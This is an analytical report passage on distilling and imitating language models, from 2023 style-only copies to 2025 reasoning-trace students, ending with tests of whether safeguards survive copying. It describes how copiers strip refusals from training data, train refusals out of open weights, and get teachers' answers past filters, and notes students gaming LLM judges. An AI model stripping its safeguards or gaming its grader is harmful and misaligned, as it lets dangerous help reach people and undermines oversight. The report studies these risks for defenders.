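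The clearest evidence that a model can be better at a task but preferred less often comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), in which Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on twelve collections of instructions and answers. Training on a collection of problems with worked solutions by people raised the share of school mathematics problems that the model solved from 14.5 to 40.0 percent, yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in only 6 percent of comparisons. The model trained on ShareGPT solved 27.0 percent of the problems and won 70.5 percent of the comparisons. Answers average 358 tokens in the ShareGPT collection and 53 in the collection of worked solutions. Across all the models in the paper, GPT-4's preference rose strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer.

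### A series of copies under controlled conditions

Vicuna's scores cover only a few models, so they cannot show whether training on more of ChatGPT's answers would have closed the rest of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues had studied this question in May 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

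The data for broad imitation came from answers that were already public: about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a collection that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests were varied. On a standard measure of shared wording, a typical request overlapped with its closest match by 8 percent, compared with 61 percent in an older instruction collection. Narrow data is therefore not an obvious explanation for the results.

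The first results looked like Vicuna's. The researchers paid 71 crowd workers to compare the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without telling them which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so the copy won less than 70 percent of the comparisons, while ChatGPT won about 30 percent. GPT-4 gave the copies slightly lower ratings but showed the same trends. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings. The researchers had left out programming because crowd workers could not judge it reliably.

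*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* then tested the same models on four benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the short programming tasks of HumanEval, and Natural Questions, whose questions are about facts found in Wikipedia. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did no better than plain LLaMA on any of the four, and on some their scores fell as the amount of imitation data grew. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

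### Broad and targeted imitation

Copying a single ability worked much better. To make targeted data for Natural Questions, the researchers picked ten questions with answers from the test's validation set, which is separate from the final test questions. They showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more of the same kind. This produced 6,000 pairs, each only a line or two long, while the broad collection had some 87,000 much longer examples. They also had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages and tested the models trained on those summaries on news articles, scoring each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary.

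| Training data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | News summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 | 30.7 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 |

For the larger model on Natural Questions, the shares of the gap closed are

$$\text{broad: } \frac{15 - 20}{31 - 20} = -45\%, \qquad \text{targeted: } \frac{27 - 20}{31 - 20} = 64\%.$$

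The smaller model shows the same pattern, with minus 50 percent for broad imitation and plus 36 percent for targeted imitation. The difference is smaller on summaries, with 27 percent for broad imitation and 50 percent for targeted.

Both figures for Natural Questions reflect answer format as well as knowledge. The scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer, so a model trained to reply in full paragraphs can lose the mark even when its reply contains the correct answer. The researchers suspected that conversational training data clashed with the format of such tests. The 6,000 pairs can cover only a small fraction of what the test asks about, so they probably taught LLaMA to answer briefly in the expected form, which brought out facts it had already learned.

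The failure of broad imitation does little to stop someone who wants only one dangerous skill, because a few thousand questions and answers in one field would be cheap to collect. But if targeted training mainly brings out what the base model already knows, it will not supply a missing step in a dangerous procedure unless the copier gets an answer that spells out that step past the provider's filters. Results on trivia and news summaries are also weak evidence about tasks in which each step depends on the last.

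Targeted training data does not always beat broad data, either. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that training LLaMA-13B on 20,000 programming examples generated by text-davinci-003 raised the share of programming tasks it solved within ten attempts from 28.6 to 34.2 percent. Training it on the broad ShareGPT collection, which contains far more text, raised the share to 34.1 percent.

### What the copies had learned

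To find out why the crowd workers were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the copies' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way twice, so they also compared two sets of its own answers to get a realistic ceiling for the resemblance. The last column below shows the share of the gap closed on each measurement.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer | Share of the gap closed |
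|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Training on ChatGPT's answers left the models' benchmark scores flat or falling, but it closed between 77 and 100 percent of the gap in style between them and ChatGPT. The models fully matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone after training on 20 million tokens. They also picked up some of its avoidance of toxic language.

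Readers have trouble detecting when a confident answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how "actor-critic" methods improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE (both are ways of training a program by reward). ChatGPT and the copy both begin with an overview, list numbered differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's points are mostly correct, but the copy's are wrong throughout. One error is that REINFORCE uses a separate "critic" for every action, when it has no critic. A crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

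### Where the knowledge comes from

The researchers' explanation is that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage that produces the base model, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on this knowledge. The amounts of text make this plausible. LLaMA-13B was trained on a trillion tokens before fine-tuning, so 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers added about one part in 7,000. The researchers thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a base would take a varied set of its answers closer in size to the pre-training data, and they were unsure whether that was feasible or worthwhile.

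On this view, imitation can even do harm. When ChatGPT states a fact that LLaMA never learned, the imitation loss still rewards LLaMA for stating it. Over many examples, LLaMA learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The researchers therefore suggested that it may be better not to train a model on a stronger model's answers.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues found independent evidence that the base model matters. They fine-tuned four base models, each with just under 7 billion parameters, on the same mixture of human and GPT answers. Average scores over six tests rose with the amount of pre-training: 22.2 for a model pre-trained on 180 billion tokens, 26.2 for 300 billion, 38.3 for LLaMA with 1 trillion and 45.7 for Llama 2 with 2 trillion. The models also differed in other ways, but after the same fine-tuning the best scored about twice as high as the worst.

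Other 2023 results contradict the strongest version of the finding, that broad imitation adds no knowledge. Vicuna's training raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score by 5 points, and LLaMA-7B gained more as the training data grew. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on their own copy of the ShareGPT data and saw its MMLU score rise from 42.3 to 49.3, in addition to the improvement in mathematics. They included no sample questions in the test prompts, which puts a base model at a disadvantage, but the Vicuna team did include them and still found a gain.

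The training settings may account for some of this. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.002, a hundred times Vicuna's, and a rate that high can damage a base model's existing knowledge. Koala, an earlier model from largely the same researchers, scored 44.7 on MMLU in the June table, below the LLaMA it started from, so their own testing does not fully explain the decline. Nobody ran the comparison that would show how much the settings mattered. Even the favourable results for 13-billion-parameter models closed only about a quarter of the MMLU gap.

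The researchers listed further reasons for caution. ChatGPT might have seen some test questions during its own training, which would exaggerate the gap. They trained their copies only to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, but a copier could also use ChatGPT to judge a copy's attempts and train it on those judgments. And they used whatever conversations were available, while a copier could choose prompts based on what the copy still gets wrong.

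The first version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* called imitation "a false promise". The published version (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) keeps the phrase in its title but concludes more mildly that imitation falls short in many ways. Researchers still cite the paper for the distinction between outputs and abilities, as *Imprinting* (2026) does. However, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained only on a teacher's text did pick up some of the teacher's benchmark knowledge.

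Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a better base model had a real advantage over imitators, while one that fine-tuned someone else's base model on private data was easier to copy. The same reasoning applies to misuse. In 2023, people who trained open models on ChatGPT's answers did not get most of its knowledge, mainly because nobody had released a base model as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI's safeguards contributed little, and OpenAI could not control when somebody would release such a model.

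Larger open models were already narrowing the gap in users' preferences. In the December ratings from LMSYS, Vicuna-33B was 19 points behind the June version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, with 70 billion parameters, was 7 points behind. A 7-point deficit corresponds to an expected win rate of 49 percent.

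## Late 2023 to 2025: copying reasoning as well as style

Models trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 learned its style but little of its knowledge, which Gudibande and colleagues attributed to weak base models. Over the next two years, developers released much stronger open-weight models, and some of the models used as teachers began to output their reasoning as well as their answers. By 2025, student models trained on that reasoning had closed most of the gap to their teachers in competition mathematics, and more than half of it in science and programming.

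### Orca: asking the teacher to explain

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers ran the first large test of explanations as training data (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, *Orca*, 2023). They trained LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base model, on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The prompts came from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and the researchers added instructions such as "think step by step" and "justify the answer". ChatGPT wrote about five million of the answers and GPT-4 another million.

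On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks with checkable answers, Orca scored 49.7, compared with 23.3 for Vicuna-13B and 48.9 for ChatGPT. On AGIEval, which uses questions from exams such as the SAT, it scored 41.7, compared with 29.3 for Vicuna and 47.2 for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was well ahead on both. Neither test rewards style, so Orca's lead over Vicuna shows that it had learned something Vicuna had not.

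It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the explanations. Orca also had dozens of times as many training examples as Vicuna, and its prompts looked much more like test questions than ShareGPT's conversations did. Some of the improvement may have come from training on data that resembled the tests.

Orca's teacher models also wrote their explanations for a reader, so the explanations left out false starts. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid this reasoning, but other developers showed theirs. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) credits the visible traces of Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 with making it possible to train small models on them.

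### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, they started from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, almost fifteen times as many as LLaMA-13B. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer in the right format. If attempt $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its weight in training was

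$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The correct ones then get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

The first version, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in all. Its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students. Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The final R1, trained further to make it more readable and useful, scored 79.8 percent.

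The team then used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six open-weight models on them, from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Llama family. These models learned only by imitating the examples, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
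| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

MATH-500 has competition problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench has problems from programming contests.

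To compute the share of the gap closed, one also needs the students' scores before training. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, list them for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, which is a reasonable stand-in for the model DeepSeek started from: 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this gives

$$\text{AIME: } \frac{72.6 - 26.7}{79.8 - 26.7} = 86\%, \qquad \text{MATH-500: } \frac{94.3 - 84.0}{97.3 - 84.0} = 77\%, \qquad \text{GPQA: } \frac{62.1 - 49.0}{71.5 - 49.0} = 58\%.$$

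Vicuna had closed 19 percent of the gap in mathematics, with GPT-4 as the judge. The share of the gap closed is lowest on GPQA, where a student model needs some scientific knowledge as well as reasoning ability.

The DeepSeek team also tested whether a student could perform as well without a teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, all well below the distilled model's scores. Traces from a strong model therefore helped the student more than long, computationally intensive reinforcement learning did. With two smaller base models, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their answers grew longer but repetitive.

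A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics did improve under reinforcement learning, so size was not the only obstacle. The model reached 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use every token it generated, whereas an outsider copying a closed model sees only as much of its reasoning as the owner chooses to show.

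### A thousand traces

Muennighoff and colleagues copied a closed model through its API, when Google still returned Gemini's reasoning traces. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer each one. They then chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted, leaving out most questions that Qwen's 7- or 32-billion-parameter model could already solve. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on those 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, compared with 192 for Vicuna on an older chip.

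Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems. Afterwards it solved 15, and its teacher solved 18. The researchers then added a trick called budget forcing: whenever the model tries to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the stop and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. With this help it solved 17. As percentages, the shares of the gap closed are

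$$\frac{50.0 - 26.7}{60.0 - 26.7} = 70\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{56.7 - 26.7}{60.0 - 26.7} = 90\%.$$

The 90 percent figure favors the student, because the teacher did not get the same help. The test has only 30 problems, so a score near 57 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, which is too large to distinguish the student from its teacher. The evidence that the student improved on the starting model is stronger, because it also gained 9 points on MATH-500 and almost 11 on GPQA.

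The researchers found that only 53.6 percent of the thousand traces reached the right answer, but they kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, cannot have taught the model much new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability was latent in the model's weights. Similarly, in 2023, 3,000 conversations were enough to make LLaMA behave like an assistant.

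Training on a thousand questions picked at random, or only for variety, gave much worse results than the selected set, while training on all 59,000 added little.

### How results grow with more data

A thousand traces still left s1 16 points behind DeepSeek's student of the same size on AIME. Guha and colleagues studied what more data adds, in over 1,000 controlled experiments. Their final collection has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was QwQ-32B. Results for smaller samples from the same collection appear in separate experiments in the paper, and together they give a rough growth curve:

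| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 78.3 | 90.6 | 65.0 | 88.6 |

On AIME, the share of the gap closed rises from 30 to 62 to 85 percent with more training examples. The GPQA results are more like Vicuna's on MT-Bench, where the score hardly moved after the first 1 percent of the data. On GPQA, 12,000 examples closed 52 percent of the gap, and a hundred times as many closed only 72 percent. Even the first jump may be partly a matter of format, since the starting score of 24.6 percent is about what a model would get by guessing among four options.

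Over all twelve tests in the paper, the average rose from 24.0 to 55.3, and the teacher's was 64.2. The student therefore closed

$$\frac{55.3 - 24.0}{64.2 - 24.0} = 78\%$$

of the gap. One of the twelve, a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, did not respond to more data, but the teacher scored only 10.3 on it and the untrained student 12.7. There was nothing to copy.

Several findings suggest that copying is easier than one might expect. Guha and colleagues found that collecting 16 answers to each of fewer questions worked about as well as collecting one answer to each of many (on science data, the averages were 36.2 and 35.0), although the background section's formula for spending a budget favours a new prompt for every answer. This would make sense if traces for different questions teach much the same habits, so that the variation between questions matters little. A copier then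 needs far fewer good questions, which can be harder to find than answers. Removing wrong answers did not help, and drawing questions from the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen.

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, had a higher average score and led it by 22 points on an Indian engineering entrance exam. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to the thousand s1 questions with traces from other models. The student's GPQA score rose from 59.6 to 63.6 with R1's traces but fell to 51.5 with those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting access to the strongest model may therefore leave a copier with a weaker one that is just as useful for training.

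A student model can even outperform its teacher. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify the political direction of 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions five times each and kept only the reasoning traces that agreed with the majority. Training on these traces raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 27.1 to 81.9 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for R1. The majority vote had removed many of R1's occasional mistakes without expert labels.

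### Why working teaches more than an answer

A student model trained only on the answer to 37 × 48 has to learn to produce 1776 in one step. A reasoning trace might include the steps 37 × 50 = 1850, 37 × 2 = 74, and 1850 − 74 = 1776. Each step is easy for a model that knows some arithmetic, and the method carries over to other problems.

In the notation of the background section, write $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer. Training on answers alone minimises $-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$. Training on traces minimises

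$$-\log p_\theta(r, a \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r).$$

Training on a reasoning trace replaces one hard prediction with many smaller ones, each based on the earlier steps. It also gives the student model much more feedback. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. The OpenThoughts traces in one sample averaged 11,600 tokens, and the student gets a target for every token. Most of these tokens are predictable, but some reflect a decision, such as which method to try or when to doubt a result.

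Those decisions seem to matter most. When Guha and colleagues removed the self-correction from 12,000 traces, the average length fell to about 300 tokens. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 5.0 on AIME instead of 34.0, and 61.8 on MATH-500 instead of 84.0. Both scores were lower than before the model was trained on any traces. The experiment reduced length and self-correction together, so it cannot separate their effects. Keeping only traces of up to 2,048 tokens, with self-correction intact, also lowered the AIME score, to 16.7.

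How well this works depends on what the base model knows. The trace for 37 × 48 helps only a model that can already work out 37 × 50. Trained on the same 100,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.3 on AIME and Llama-3.1-8B reached 37.0. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and found that the one specialised in mathematics handled long traces better.

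The base model's knowledge may itself include some copied material. The DeepSeek team acknowledge that the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such text deliberately. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found stronger signs of distillation in base models than in fine-tuned ones.

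### Students that are too small, and errors that build up

Li and colleagues trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, once with long traces and once with short, direct solutions. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics tests:

| Student size | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
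| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and above that size the advantage of long traces grew steadily. The Llama models followed roughly the same pattern. Small models can still benefit from long traces, however. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9, higher than with either alone. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on about a hundred times as many examples, beat GPT-4o on AIME by almost 20 points.

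Long traces also give a student more chances to go wrong. If it makes a mistake at one token in a thousand, it gets through a 1,000-token answer without a mistake 37 percent of the time, but through a 10,000-token trace only about once in 22,000 attempts. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe how one early error can cascade into others, which is the exposure bias discussed in the background section.

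Traces with self-correction should reduce the problem, since they include the teacher's mistakes and recoveries, but they do not eliminate it. On AIME, an early OpenThoughts model wrote about 9,000 tokens when its answer was right and 19,500 when it was wrong. Harder problems take longer anyway, so not all of the difference comes from models failing to recover from mistakes.

Rare facts are harder to pass on than methods. A student model can't derive somebody's date of birth as it might a formula, and a given fact will rarely appear in traces about other questions. The results fit this, since the distilled models closed a smaller share of the gap on GPQA than on AIME. But GPQA mixes knowledge with reasoning, and the DeepSeek team did not report testing the distilled models on obscure facts. Longer thinking does not yet make up for missing knowledge either, according to *Test-Time Scaling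 in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which covers 14 reasoning models, including some of DeepSeek's distilled ones.

### On-policy distillation

A direct remedy for errors that build up is to let the student write and have the teacher correct it. Agarwal and colleagues call this on-policy distillation, because the training text comes from the student's own current behaviour (its "policy"). For a prompt $x$, the student writes an answer $y$, and training minimises

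$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big].$$

The inner sum measures how far the student's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the teacher's $q$ at one position. As in the matching loss, it is smallest when the two agree. But the student now writes $y$, so it gets corrections in the situations it will meet in use. If it writes that 37 × 48 is 37 × 50 − 37 × 3, the teacher gives the final "3" a low probability, and the correction applies to that token. In reinforcement learning, the student would learn only that the final result was wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* makes the same point about reinforcement learning's sparse feedback.

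Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over the students, the gains were 2.1 times as large as those from the usual methods in summarising, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. The students had already had some fine-tuning, because a teacher cannot usefully correct incoherent text.

On-policy distillation has since become common. Fu, Huang and colleagues point to public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all open-weight models from China. But *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method can fail even when the teacher scores higher than the student. The two must have compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher must offer something the student's training did not already cover.

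For someone copying a closed model, the obstacle is $q$, because an API that returns only the teacher's own text does not supply the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student earns a reward when its answers look like the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps learning as the student improves. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in a test on chat prompts. But GPT-4o scored the test, so the result has the same weakness as Vicuna's, in that it measures how good the answers look more than what the student knows.

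Other methods have the teacher score the student's attempts in words or build a marking scheme for each prompt, according to *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes all these methods from ordinary imitation by their feedback, which has to concern what the student writes now rather than a fixed set of answers.

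### Using a teacher to run reinforcement learning

A teacher can also help by writing practice problems, choosing the hard ones and grading attempts, without providing any text for the student to imitate. Muennighoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark answers and sort questions by subject, and Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how difficult programming questions were. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often grade attempts by checking the final number or running the code.

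Other subjects need a judge, and the DeepSeek team found that a language model graded reliably when it had a reference answer and the answers were short. It was much less reliable on essays and other open-ended work. On such tasks, a student model tends to find ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Grading would also be expensive, because a training run on the scale of R1-Zero's would mean millions of grading requests.

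In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert doubts, for both reasons, that developers use the strongest closed models as graders. He thinks distillation matters most before reinforcement learning begins, when traces give a model its first reasoning habits. This would help because, under R1's training formula, a model that fails all 16 attempts at a question learns nothing from it. Training on traces first can bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. Lambert expects copying to contribute less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

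The methods differ in what they require from the teacher's owner:

| Method | What the copier needs | Is a text-only API enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | The teacher's answers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on traces | The teacher's full working | Only if the owner shows it |
| On-policy distillation with probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for the student's text | No |
| On-policy distillation with scores or a discriminator | The teacher's answers or written feedback | Yes |
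| Reinforcement learning with the teacher's help | Tasks or grades written by the teacher | Yes, but grading can be expensive |

Hiding the traces directly blocks only the second method. How much a summary of the reasoning still reveals became an important question for defenders in 2026. If the teacher has open weights, as R1 and QwQ do, anyone with enough computing power can use all five methods.

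### How far the 2023 conclusion still stands

The claim that copies pick up a teacher's style but not its abilities no longer holds for reasoning. On problems with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't improve the score, students closed most of the gap to teachers several times their size. The skill also carried over between subjects. In one of Guha and colleagues' experiments, a student trained only on programming traces scored 47.3 on GPQA, a science benchmark, almost as much as one trained on science (48.8). Reasoning is therefore hard to classify as either broad or targeted imitation, because students learn widely useful skills from narrow training data.

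Gudibande and colleagues were right that base models are important, and later work provides much better evidence for this. A thousand traces could turn Qwen2.5-32B into a strong reasoner because Alibaba's training had already given it most of the ability it needed. Gudibande and colleagues also expected broad copying to take far more data than anyone had used. The OpenThoughts collection covers only three subjects, yet it would come to about 14 billion tokens, roughly ninety times the largest set they tried, if all its traces were as long as those in the sample.

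Their doubts about factual knowledge have also held up, although researchers have tested this less thoroughly than mathematics. Someone who trains a copy for a dangerous task can expect it to plan and check its work far better than the copies of 2023, but it will probably still lack any fact that was in neither the base model nor the traces.

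## Do safeguards survive copying? Tests from 2023 to 2026

A student model trained on ChatGPT's answers learns from the refusals as well as the help. If ChatGPT declines to write an insult, the imitation loss rewards the student for producing a similar refusal, as it would for any other answer. Copying could therefore spread caution along with ability, and a copy might be less dangerous than those who argue against relying on the API assume.

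In 2023, ChatGPT's safeguards partly survived copying. Gudibande and colleagues tested their copies on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for a model to continue, and used a program to rate the toxicity of the results. The copies were significantly less toxic than plain LLaMA, and they became less toxic the more of ChatGPT's answers they had trained on. They had learned to decline in much the same way as ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be harmless, and the copiers got part of the benefit without doing that work themselves.

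However, this is weak evidence about misuse. Even plain LLaMA averaged above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means not toxic at all, and a polite answer can still explain how to do serious harm.

### Why a student may not keep its teacher's refusals

Whoever trains a model on ChatGPT's answers chooses which answers to include. In 2023, hobbyists deleted ChatGPT's refusals from copies of the ShareGPT conversations and shared the edited versions. People can do this without meaning harm, since refusals make a chatbot less useful and Chatbot Arena voters rated models lower for refusing.

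Even a developer who keeps every refusal when copying a model's answers may have too few of them. If nearly all the refusals concern insults, the student model learns little about refusing requests for dangerous chemistry. Collections of reasoning traces are an extreme case, because teacher models refuse almost no problems in mathematics, programming and science. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, benign data can also weaken refusals that a model already had. A developer who only wants to improve a model's mathematics can make it less cautious without noticing.

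Finally, whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues point out that only one person has to do this, because that person can then share the altered model with everyone else. The provider of a closed model can fix a weakness for all its users at once, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

Anthropic argues that unauthorised copies of its Claude models are unlikely to keep their safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know which answers were used to train those copies. DeepSeek's distilled models are easier to study, since their teacher model and the models they started from are also open.

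### Students of DeepSeek-R1

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the student with 70 billion parameters. They compared it with its teacher, R1, with Llama 3.3, the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to make it, and with OpenAI's closed model o3-mini. The tests included 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 requests to run unsafe code, and 200 conversations in which the model was told to deceive another model with phishing messages. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows the percentage it considered safe:

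| Model | Policy violations | Cyberattacks | Unsafe code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| Distilled Llama 70B (student) | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama, its starting model, on all four tests. Its cyberattack scores fell between Llama's and those of its teacher, R1, which is consistent with the student copying R1's behaviour. But on policy violations and unsafe code, the student scored below both models, which copying alone cannot explain. The training seems to have damaged Llama's refusals without fully replacing them with R1's. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning degraded Llama's earlier safety training.

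On 250 harmless requests, some of which sound suspicious, the student gave a full answer to 94.8 percent and Llama to 96.8 percent. The difference is only five requests, but in the other results the student was more compliant than Llama. When the testers asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information.

The student was 11 points safer than Llama on hate and toxicity, the one area that the 2023 experiment had measured, but more than 20 points less safe in some other categories of policy violation, including security risks. A test of toxic language alone would have suggested that copying R1 had made the model safer.

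When the student complied, its help was more useful than Llama's. Zhou and colleagues had a model rate the social engineering in the phishing conversations from 0 to 5. Llama averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89. Refusal counts don't measure this effect, because a model that reasons better can do more harm with the same number of unsafe answers.

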